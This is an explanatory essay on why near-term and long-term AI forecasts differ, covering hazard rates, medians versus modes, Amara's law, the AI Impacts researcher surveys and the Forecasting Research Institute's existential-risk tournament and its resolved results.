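# Why expectations about AI differ between near and distant time horizons

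## Forecast horizons and what it means for two outlooks to differ

People who forecast the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) often expect rapid change within a year or two but still put the largest changes decades away. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), for example, a panel of AI experts surveyed in April and May 2026 expected that by the end of the year AI systems would complete, with an 80% success rate, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The same panel's median year for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2050. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least nine tenths of the useful work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human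 labour.

The experts expected a doubling in eight months and then a wait of about 25 years. Neither answer is obviously wrong, and it takes some work to tell whether they conflict.

A forecast horizon is the time between when a forecast is made and the date it is about. Near forecasts extend up to five years ahead and distant ones more than ten, though some studies use different cutoffs. AI researchers, company heads, economists and superforecasters make both kinds. Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly on political and economic questions about a year ahead. Distant forecasts have changed considerably. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) found that prediction markets and models based on computing power now put AGI in the 2030s, while expert forecasts five years earlier had put it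 around mid-century.

The panel's two answers also concern different things, since task length is a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for AI systems, while AGI covers nearly all office work. Questions about the near future tend to be narrow and measurable, while those about the distant future tend to be broad. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement over AGI dates to people having different targets in mind, whether what a system can do, how widely firms deploy it, or how much society changes. Isolating the effect of the horizon requires keeping the event the same and changing only the date.

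### A timing forecast is a curve

A forecaster has some probability that an event will have happened by any given future date. The curve of this cumulative probability over time never falls, because anything that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2050. It may level off below 100% if the forecaster thinks the event might never happen.

Researchers reconstruct such curves from a few answers. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, took three pairs of a year and a probability from each respondent, fitted a smooth curve to each set of three, and averaged the curves. For high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the average curve gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The analyst's choices affect these results. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse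 survey forecasts of AI timelines?* rates the numerical effect of combining respondents by the median instead of the mean as high, and the effect of more flexible curves as minimal.

The median year is the year the curve crosses 50%. The panel's published median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Half of 80% is 40%, so at face value the panel put the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40%. Without that assumption, the median year is between 2050 and 2065.

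The mode is the single most likely year, when the cumulative probability curve rises most steeply. In a symmetrical forecast, the mode and median are the same. Timing forecasts are seldom symmetrical, because a future event cannot happen before today but could happen decades from now. Probability is therefore concentrated near the present, with a long tail of later years. The tail moves the median later, because half the probability must fall on each side of it, but does not change the mode.

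*Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) illustrates this with a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, of when AI will at least match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that it will happen by then, and his median is 2030. Although he has a reputation for short timelines, his 10% to 90% range is wide, running from 2027 to some time after 2050.

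Journalists have confused the mode with the median. The title year of *AI 2027* was Kokotajlo's mode, but his median had already moved to 2028, as a team member wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* when the scenario came out. Several newspapers later compared that old mode with newer figures based on medians, which made his change of mind look bigger than it was. His organisation, the AI Futures Project, published a correction, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

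### Unlikely soon, likely eventually

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 4% chance of happening in any given year, provided it has not happened before. This chance is the yearly hazard, and here it is constant. The probability that the event does not happen in n years is 0.96ⁿ, so the probability that it happens within n years is 1 − 0.96ⁿ.

| Years from now | Chance that it has not happened | Chance that it has happened |
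|---|---|---|
| 5 | 82% | 18% |
| 10 | 66% | 34% |
| 17 | 50% | 50% |
| 25 | 36% | 64% |

A forecaster who gives an event the same small chance every year can consistently say that it probably won't happen in the next ten years but probably will in the next twenty-five. The yearly chance doesn't have to rise, because the total chance grows with the number of years.

The mode and median are also far apart in this example. The event has a 4% probability of happening in the first year, 3.84% in the second (4% of the remaining 96%), and slightly less in each later year. The most likely single year is therefore the next one, even though the forecaster is 96% sure the event won't happen then, while the median is 17 years away. If ten years pass without the event and the forecaster keeps the annual hazard at 4%, the median will still be 17 years away. The receding date may mean the hazard was too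 high all along, but even with exactly the right hazard, the chance of a decade without the event is about two in three.

The researchers' HLMI curve is close to this pattern. Reaching 10% about four years after the survey takes an average hazard of roughly 2.6% a year, and going from 10% to 50% over the next twenty years takes roughly 2.9%. Nearly the same yearly chance therefore produces both "one in ten by 2027" and "even odds by 2047", even though they sound like different outlooks.

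Kokotajlo's curve has a different shape. Ord reads it as giving a 28% chance that the event happens in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next and 13% in the one after. The hazard, which is the chance that the event happens in a given term if it hasn't happened earlier, is therefore 28%, then 49%, then 35%. It rises and then falls, as it would for someone who suspects that present methods will either succeed fairly soon or stall.

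Ord thinks a substantial amount of the public disagreement about when transformative AI will arrive comes from people describing different parts of similar probability distributions. Some people emphasize that it could arrive within a few years, while others respond that ten or twenty years is more likely than a few. Both statements are true of Ord's own forecast, which has a median of 2038 and gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years.

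### Four claims that sound alike

Someone who remarks that near and distant outlooks on AI "differ" could mean at least four things, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that people expect different things in the near term than in the distant future. Testing it requires only their forecasts, ideally from the same people at both horizons, and the outcomes don't need to be known. The claim is nearly uninformative without a description of how the expectations differ, because any forecaster who believes in change will describe 2050 differently from next year.

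It is a much stronger claim to say that the outlooks contradict each other, because it means that no single curve or coherent set of beliefs could include both. A person who gives an event a 30% chance by 2040 and a 20% chance by 2050 has contradicted themselves. The 2026 panel's two headline answers don't show a contradiction. They conflict only if one also assumes that task length will keep doubling at the same pace and that a system with a long enough task length amounts to AGI, and a panellist can reject either assumption. Showing a contradiction requires asking the same people linked questions and stating the assumptions that link them.

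A comparison of near and distant forecasts also has to use questions of the same form. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents how likely high-level machine intelligence was by given years, and asked the other half by what year it would have a given probability. The first group put a 50% chance 34 years away, and the second put it 17 years away. Respondents were assigned at random, so the 17-year gap is a product of the wording. If a researcher compares a near forecast in one form with a distant forecast in the other, part of any difference may come from the wording rather than the horizon.

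The remaining two claims are about errors, so testing them requires forecasts at both horizons whose outcomes are known. The first is that errors run in different directions, for example that people expect too much of the near future and too little of the distant one. Testing this also requires a record of whether each forecast was too high or too low. The second is that errors are larger at one horizon than at the other, which can be tested using the size of each error, regardless of direction.

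Forecast errors can differ in size without differing in direction, and vice versa. Suppose one forecaster expects an invention in two years and another invention in twenty, but they arrive after three and thirty. Both forecasts are too early. The distant error is ten times as large in years but identical as a proportion of the forecast, so a comparison of size has to specify the unit. A second forecaster expects inventions in four years and in twenty, and they arrive after six and eighteen. Both errors are two years, but the first forecast is too early and the second is too late.

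### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters call the settling of a question its resolution. It requires a date, a criterion that people agreed on beforehand, and someone to judge whether the world has met it. For yes-or-no questions the usual measure of accuracy is then the Brier score: the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, averaged over all questions. Lower is better. For a forecaster who says 80% twice and is right once:

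- the event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- the event does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

The average is 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50% to everything. Good forecasters do far better. In October 2025, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 on a leaderboard that the Forecasting Research Institute runs, against 0.101 for the language model GPT-4.5. A score of 0.081 is what a person would earn by putting about 72% on the correct answer every time. (Machines have caught up since: Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions.)

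A Brier score squares each error, which removes its sign, so the score measures the size of errors but not their direction. Forecasters can find the direction by comparing the average probability they gave with the share of events that happened. For example, a forecaster who gave each of ten milestones a 30% chance of arriving on time, when six did, underestimated how many would.

Nobody can yet compute either figure for a set of forecasts about 2050. A question such as "will this happen by the end of 2050?" can resolve as "yes" on any day before then, but it cannot resolve as "no" until the date has passed, unless the event becomes impossible. Barring such cases, the only questions resolved by 2030 or 2035 will be those whose event has already happened, and on that sample every forecaster who gave less than 100% will appear to have been too cautious. Forecasts about AGI will still be hard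 to judge in 2051, because whether it arrived is a single outcome, which gives little evidence of whether 40% was a good forecast.

Researchers can score only forecasts that have resolved. When the Forecasting Research Institute revisited its long-range 2022 tournament in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, it had 38 near-term questions to score, all resolved by mid-2025. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting. Evidence about the accuracy of long-range forecasts has to come from elsewhere, chiefly from old forecasts about other technologies and politics.

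### Amara's law

The best-known generalisation about near and distant outlooks is Amara's law, that people tend to overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Roy Amara was president of the Institute for the Future, a Californian forecasting organisation. Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* (2026) dates the remark to 1978, but the date is doubtful. Paul Saffo, who worked under Amara from 1984, could not identify where it first appeared and guessed that it was in a report from the 1960s or perhaps the 1970s. According to Saffo, whose account appears in a footnote by Ridley in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, Amara did not name the law, felt uneasy at having his name on it, and regarded it as a rule of thumb.

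Amara was not the first to express this idea. In *Libraries of the Future* (1965), J.C.R. Licklider called it a "modern maxim" that people overestimate what can be done in one year and underestimate what can be done in five or ten. Bill Gates made the same contrast between two years and ten in the 1996 edition of *The Road Ahead*, and the quotation site WIST (2023) treats his version as the first with those numbers. Saffo credits Amara with stating the idea crisply and tying it to business forecasting.

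The versions of Amara's law differ in the time horizons they specify. Licklider and Gates name theirs, and neither goes past ten years, so their "long run" ends where distant forecasts of AI begin. Amara's wording gives no dates, so a defender of the law can always reply that the long run has not arrived yet. Ridley guesses that people expect too much for the first ten years, too little for the first twenty, and about the right amount at fifteen.

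Amara's law also concerns the *effect* of a technology, which depends on people adopting it. Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026) attributes short-run overestimates to the friction that new products meet in real organisations, such as procurement, training, compatibility and users' settled habits. Capability, or what a system can do in a laboratory, is a separate matter. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that over the previous 18 months nearly every group except the heads of AI companies had expected slower progress than occurred. People can underestimate near-term capability while overestimating near-term impact, so Todd's finding does not refute the law, but it does show that the law's first half did not hold for capability in that period.

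Finally, the law is a claim about the direction of errors, not their size. It would hold if short-run forecasts missed slightly and long-run forecasts missed by a lot, or the reverse, so readers cannot use it to decide which outlook to trust more.

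## Surveys of AI researchers, 2016 to 2024

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research project AI Impacts has run four times, is the longest-running record of what AI researchers expect. Its questions have hardly changed, and many cover several dates, so the answers show how near and distant expectations relate within one group and how both change from round to round.

### Who answered

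Every respondent had recently published at a leading AI conference or journal. The 2016 and 2022 rounds went to authors from two venues and drew 352 and 738 responses. In 2023 AI Impacts invited authors from six venues, and 2,778 responded. The fourth round, the latest that AI Impacts lists, took place in December 2024. AI Impacts released the results in 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

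The 2023 round is the best documented. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the organisers found email addresses for 20,066 authors. Of these addresses, 18,459 worked, and 15% of the people reached answered at least one question. After a pilot that compared paid and unpaid invitations, the organisers offered every participant $50. The response rate in 2016 was somewhat higher, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

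Of the invited researchers, 85% did not respond, and people with unusual views may have been keener to reply. However, the invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few people can have left because a question annoyed them. AI Impacts did find one imbalance that affects the dates. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee. Grace and colleagues found that this group expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 11 years sooner than the rest, so a fully representative sample would probably have given slightly earlier dates.

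Even a representative sample of AI researchers may not forecast well. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents know the technology but may lack general forecasting skill or knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect progress.

### From three answers to one curve

The researchers fitted a gamma distribution to each respondent's three answers. This distribution has two adjustable numbers, so it can match two answers exactly but usually not all three. Tom Adamczewski, who reanalysed the 2023 answers for AI Impacts, found some very poor fits. One respondent had given an event a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve implied 99.98%. When Adamczewski used curves flexible enough to match all three answers, the combined forecast barely changed, because most of the original fits had been acceptable.

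The method of combining individual forecasts matters far more. Suppose nine researchers give an event a 1% chance by some early date and a tenth gives it 90%. The mean is about 10% and the median is 1%. For a much later date, nine might say 99% and the tenth 10%, which makes the mean about 90% and the median 99%. Averaging therefore gives a higher probability than the typical respondent does for early dates and a lower one for late dates. Adamczewski found this pattern for HLMI, for full automation of labour (FAOL) and for all four individual occupations in the survey.

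His preferred version takes the median and pools the HLMI and FAOL answers, because he considers the two questions to be about nearly the same thing. The table compares this version with the original method.

| Question and method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

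The published median for full automation of labor (FAOL) is 2116, while Adamczewski's rerun of the method gives 2110. The same answers can yield a 20% chance of full automation by 2031 or by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103 or by 2843, depending on how they are analyzed. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean, but he is much more confident that a headline should show how widely people disagree. In the pooled answers, a quarter of researchers put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

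### The 2023 outlook by horizon

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked AI researchers about 39 tasks, counting a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get a system to do it within a year if it chose to. Respondents gave 33 of the 39 at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. Several had at least an even chance by 2028, including building a payment-processing website from scratch, fine-tuning a language model without help, and writing a song that listeners could not tell from a new one by a popular musician.

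Grace and colleagues list the six tasks that the respondents put further away:

| Task | Years until an even chance, from 2023 |
|---|---|
| Work out the equations that govern a virtual world | 12 |
| Replicate a high-quality machine-learning paper | 12 |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 17 |
| Research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper | 19 |
| Prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals | 22 |
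| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 27 |

Against HLMI's 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047, FAOL had a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance only by 2116.

The HLMI answers fit a nearly constant hazard of just under 3% a year, and the FAOL answers fit a lower one that is just as steady. For FAOL, reaching 10% in 14 years takes a hazard of about 0.75% a year, and going from 10% to 50% over the following 79 years takes about 0.74%. The hazard therefore changes little between the near and distant future in either forecast. The larger difference is between respondents, since those who considered tasks gave the event nearly four times the yearly chance that those who considered occupations did.

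The hazard is steady in the averaged curve, but it may not be for an individual researcher. In the raw data Adamczewski reports, the median answers from respondents asked to name years were 5 years for a 10% chance of HLMI, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. These figures imply a hazard that rises from about 2% a year to nearly 4% and then to about 5%. Someone with this view thinks HLMI is unlikely soon because the field isn't ready, and expects the yearly chance to keep rising.

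Averaging forecasts hides how steeply individual forecasts rise. People who expect HLMI early push the average up quickly in the first decades, but once their forecasts are near 100% they can add little more. Any further rise has to come from people who think HLMI is very distant or impossible. In the averaged HLMI curve, the chance of HLMI arriving in a given year, if it has not arrived already, drops to about 1.4% after 2047. The averaged FAOL curve takes more than seven centuries to rise from 50% to 80%.

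AI Impacts asked researchers to assume that high-level machine intelligence exists and estimate the chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for instance tenfold, within two years and within thirty. The median answers were 20% and 80%. Another group, asked about machines vastly better than humans at every profession, gave medians of 10% and 60%. In both cases, the implied yearly chance of the change, if it hasn't already happened, falls with time. For the speed-up, it is about 11% in the first two years and 5% afterwards. So when researchers are given a specific reason for rapid change, they put a good part of the probability close to the starting date.

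### Tasks and occupations

The HLMI question is about every *task*, whereas FAOL means machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than humans. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, or perhaps one complicated task, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. FAOL should therefore be at least as likely as HLMI by any given date. But the respondents as a group put the median date for FAOL 69 years later than the one for HLMI. The gap also exceeded sixty years in 2016 and 2022.

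AI Impacts put each question to a different random group, 1,714 people for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 774 for full automation of labor (FAOL), so no one contradicted themselves. Random assignment also means the groups should have held similar views before they read the question, so something in the questions produced the gap between their answers.

Grace and colleagues do not know why forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) differed, but they suggest several possible reasons. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The FAOL group had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated, so they were already thinking about jobs that are hard to automate when they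 reached the main question. Some may have pictured physical work when they read "occupation", or may have estimated when employers would replace people, although the instructions told them to consider feasibility, not adoption.

The hard cases seem the most likely of these explanations to have a large effect. Disruption to science would have to be very likely and very long to account for a gap of seven decades. If respondents read the question as being about adoption, that could also account for much of the gap, and part of the FAOL forecast would then be about impact rather than capability.

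A third estimate comes from AI Impacts, which asked respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years. That is much closer to the 24 years respondents gave for HLMI, the question about tasks, than to the 93 they gave for FAOL. The calculation does not account for acceleration, although 60% of respondents thought their area had progressed faster in the second half of their time in it and only 17% thought the first half had been faster.

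The FAOL median of 2116 is a poor summary of opinion. When Adamczewski plotted the individual probabilities for 2080 and 2100, they fell into two clusters, one near zero and one near 100%. The median falls between the two groups' views and does not reflect a consensus that full automation is a century off. The HLMI answers did not divide this way.

Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey results. Seven reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one also gave the later date for FAOL.

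### Asking for a year or for a probability

Some respondents to the survey answered fixed-probability questions, giving the years in which an event's chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Others answered fixed-year questions, giving the chance that the event would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years (or 10, 20 and 50 years for most of the other milestones). Each respondent got the same type of question throughout. Fixed-year questions produced later forecasts in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and in 2023 the forecast wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was twice as long with them as with fixed-probability questions.

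The doubling holds across the whole curve. In the raw answers, the medians were 5 years for a 10% chance of HLMI and 20 years for a 50% chance under one form of the question, and 10 and 40 years under the other. So the wording does not create a difference between near and distant outlooks if a reader compares answers within one form.

Mixing the two question forms creates an apparent jump in the hazard rate. A reader who took the 10% chance within 10 years from the fixed-year group and the 50% chance within 20 years from the fixed-probability group would conclude that researchers expect a hazard of 1% a year in the first decade and almost 6% a year in the second, a forecast that no group of respondents gave.

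The same effect appears in forecasts for single occupations. Among respondents who were given a year and asked for a probability, the median probability that retail sales work could be automated by 2043 was 50%. Among those who were given the probability and asked for the year, about 85% named a date earlier than 2043. Grace and colleagues do not know which form of the question is more accurate, so they weight the two equally, and the published date of 2047 combines two quite different answers.

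### How the forecasts moved

| Round | Median year for HLMI | Median year for FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The HLMI median moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and then by 13 years between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period in which ChatGPT came out. The 2023 survey added four venues to the original two, but this does not explain the change, since researchers who published in the new venues held views similar to those of researchers from the original two.

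The year by which HLMI had a 10% chance moved by only two years, from 2029 to 2027. Researchers need not have revised their distant outlook much more than their near one to produce both this small shift and the larger one in the median. The 2022 answers imply that HLMI, if it had not already arrived, had a chance of arriving of about 1.5% a year up to 2029 and 1.9% a year afterwards. In 2023 the figures were 2.6% and 2.9%. Both had risen by somewhat more than half, and an increase of that kind moves a distant median by many more years than a nearby 10% mark.

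The median for FAOL is even more sensitive to small changes in belief. It moved 28 years later and then 48 years earlier. If the chance of FAOL is assumed to be the same every year, the second shift corresponds to raising that chance from about 0.5% to about 0.75%. Few people can tell by introspection which of those two chances they believe. When an event seems this unlikely in any one year, its median date carries very little information.

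Forecasts for individual tasks moved less. For the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the median date came forward by one year on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. Since 2016, however, most task forecasts have moved later. Grace and colleagues report that 15 of the 18 tasks they compared had later dates in the newer surveys and three had earlier ones. Between 2016 and 2022, then, researchers postponed the near milestones but left their HLMI forecast unchanged.

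That pattern resembles the first half of Amara's law but is weak evidence for the law. Forecasters who keep the same hazard rate (the chance that the event happens in a given year if it hasn't happened already) will also move their median date later as years pass without the event. Respondents' later opinions also don't show whether earlier forecasts were accurate.

### Extinction with and without a deadline

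AI Impacts also asked about the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power by humanity. In 2023 it randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the question.

| Version | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it, no time limit | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it, no time limit | 10% | 19.4% |

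Anything that happens within 100 years also happens within unlimited time, so the answer with no deadline should be at least as high as the 100-year answer. The mean was 1.8 percentage points higher without the deadline and the median was the same, so the deadline made little or no difference.

Respondents may have a good reason for this. If AI is going to cause a catastrophe of this kind, it may well do so within a century. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* considered it far-fetched that much of the risk lies more than 100 years away. The HLMI forecast supports that view, since it gives an 80% chance of HLMI before 2110. The FAOL forecast doesn't support it, because anyone who gives full automation less than an even chance by 2116 should expect a good share of the danger to come after the 2120s.

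The other possibility is that respondents asked about extinction choose a small round number and pay little attention to the dates. Answers to the third version support this explanation. Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined, yet its median was 10%, compared with 5% for all of them. When answers are this inconsistent, a difference of 1.8 points between two horizons can't show that respondents were considering the horizon. The 5% is better read as evidence that many researchers take the risk seriously than as a forecast for any period.

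### Forecasts that have come due

The survey is hard to score because feasibility depends on what a laboratory *could* do within a year. A public success proves that a task is feasible, but the lack of one may only mean that nobody has tried.

In the 2016 survey, the median near-term forecasts were 2024 for machine translation at the level of a fluent amateur and 2026 for a good high-school history essay. Chatbots could write such essays by 2023, about three years early, and translation arrived roughly on time. The software milestones in the 2023 survey also look early or on time. Most members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had expected AI to handle three-hour software tasks, at an 80% success rate, by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that it did so in April. Coding agents that can handle tasks of that length could plausibly build websites and fine-tune models well before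 2028. A few early arrivals don't prove that the forecasts were too cautious, since about half of all events should arrive before a well-judged median date.

The distant forecasts for mathematics were wrong by a much wider margin. According to Todd, the median researcher in the December 2024 round expected AI to solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. The forecast in the 2023 round was 27 years, or about 2050, so the expected date had, if anything, moved later. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow.

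That solution came less than two years into an expected wait of about thirty. Under a constant hazard, a median of 2054 implies about a 4% chance of success by September 2026, so the forecast made the event unlikely but possible. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027, almost exactly what the researchers' median implies under the same assumption. The other mathematical task on the list, proving publishable theorems, also came early. Researchers in 2023 expected it to take 22 years, but by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems.

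In 2023, AI Impacts asked the FAOL group which occupations would be among the last that machines could take over. They named the computer and mathematical category most often.

Two of the six tasks that researchers expected to be more than ten years away arrived within about three. The two are closely related, and a breakthrough in one was always likely to bring the other, so they are weaker evidence than two independent misses would be. Forecasts for tasks that arrive early can also be scored before the others, such as the 17-year forecast for home wiring, which runs until 2040. HLMI will provide little evidence in the meantime, because researchers gave it only a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and its absence at the end of that year would fit their forecast.

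## A 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk

Unlike the AI Impacts surveys, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament recruited superforecasters and rewarded good answers. From June to October 2022, superforecasters and specialists estimated the chances that AI, nuclear weapons, disease or other causes would kill much of humanity by 2030, 2050 and 2100. They also forecast dozens of smaller developments. By mid-2025, enough of those outcomes were known to check whether the people who were right about the near future held any particular view of the distant future.

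### How the tournament worked

The tournament, abbreviated XPT, had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Most of the experts specialized in AI, nuclear war, biological threats or existential risk in general. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar 2023) reverses the two numbers, but 88 superforecasters answered the questions about AI risk, which is more than the 80 it reports. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (Clancy 2023) counts 59 questions where the institute counts 172, probably because many questions covered several dates and the institute counts each date separately.

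Everyone forecast the main risks. Each person also received a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions, and some people answered all 45. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the four stages in an interview that Rodriguez and Harris (2024) published as *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*:

1. Each person forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers.
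2. Superforecasters worked in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, and they revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts argued with each other and revised again.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could make further changes.

Participants explained their numbers in writing throughout, and produced more than five million words. Prizes went to good explanations as well as good forecasts.

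Outcomes after 2030 were too distant to wait for, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring for those forecasts. Each person gave their own forecast and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, with more accurate predictions earning higher scores. Someone who expects the others to work hard at finding the truth has a reason to do the same, because a good estimate of the truth is then likely to be close to their answers.

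The weakness of reciprocal scoring is that it also rewards familiarity with the people whose forecasts are being predicted. Participants with high scores gave lower estimates of risk, but this may not mean that the lower estimates are better. Superforecasters earned their higher scores by predicting other superforecasters, and the experts predicted their fellow experts about as well as superforecasters did. Superforecasters are a fairly small social circle who have spent years discussing forecasts with one another. Hadshar notes some evidence that reciprocal scores correlate with accuracy on short-range forecasts, but nobody knows whether that extends to 2100.

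The experts were an unusual sample too, and their answers do not represent AI researchers in general. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement worry about AI. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out. The experts who stayed may have been the ones most interested in existential risk.

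### Risk estimates for 2030, 2050 and 2100

The tournament defined extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000, and a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Hadshar reports these median chances that AI would cause each:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
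| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The gap between the experts' and superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk grows with the time horizon in percentage points but shrinks as a ratio. The two groups barely differ in percentage points about extinction by 2030, but they are about one point apart by 2050 and 2.6 points apart by 2100. The experts' figure is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100. The ratio for 2030 deserves little weight, since few people can tell a chance of one in a million from one in ten thousand. In a separate survey of the public, the institute found that asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk about a millionfold.

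The yearly hazards are more informative. Between 2030 and 2050 the superforecasters' medians imply an extinction risk from AI of about 0.0015% a year, and between 2050 and 2100 about 0.007%. The experts' medians imply 0.054% a year in the earlier period and 0.038% in the later one. So the superforecasters expected the yearly danger to keep rising after 2050, while the experts placed the worst of it in the 2030s and 2040s. (These are medians at three separate dates, not one person's curve, so the rates are approximate.)

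The experts were more pessimistic about some risks, but not all. Both groups put the chance of extinction by 2100 from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%. History is a better guide to this risk than to the others.

The groups' different expectations about when advanced AI would arrive also don't explain much of the disagreement. Participants forecast when a single system would pass a two-hour Turing test against hostile questioners and meet three other criteria. The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the AI experts' was 2046. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that AGI, defined here as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or transform the economy as profoundly, had arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to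 6%. The experts' figure therefore went from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times. When the same question ran to 2200, the answers were 3% and 7%, so extending the horizon narrowed the ratio more than agreeing on a date for AGI did.

Karger found that the two groups disagreed less about what AI would be able to do than about how it would affect the world. The experts expected an AI system to have written three New York Times bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters by 2050. AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2100, while superforecasters gave just under 3%, although only five AI experts answered that question.

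Participants also gave contradictory answers to two questions in the survey after the tournament. In one, they estimated the chance of transformative AI by 2070, defined as any scenario in which a year's world output exceeds the previous record by more than 15%. In the other, they estimated the chance of such growth by 2100.

| Median chance | Transformative AI by 2070 | Growth above 15% by 2100 |
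|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (78) | 3.8% | 3% |
| All experts (58) | 16% | 10% |
| AI experts only (23) | 15% | 5% |

The right-hand column has the later deadline, so its probabilities should be at least as high as those in the left. If every respondent had been consistent, the medians would have been too. Some of the skilled forecasters and some of the AI experts must therefore have given the nearer date the higher chance, presumably because the words "transformative AI" brought a vivid scenario to mind and a question about economic growth did not.

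### The first 38 results

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 resolved questions, on AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the actual results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. MATH contains problems from mathematics competitions, MMLU contains multiple-choice exams from secondary school to postgraduate level, and QuALITY contains questions about long texts.

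| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' benchmark forecasts were defensible. An outcome with a 25% chance should happen a quarter of the time, and a benchmark score can take so many values that even a good forecast may give the actual result a low probability. The olympiad forecasts are harder to defend, because both groups had thought a gold medal by then very unlikely.

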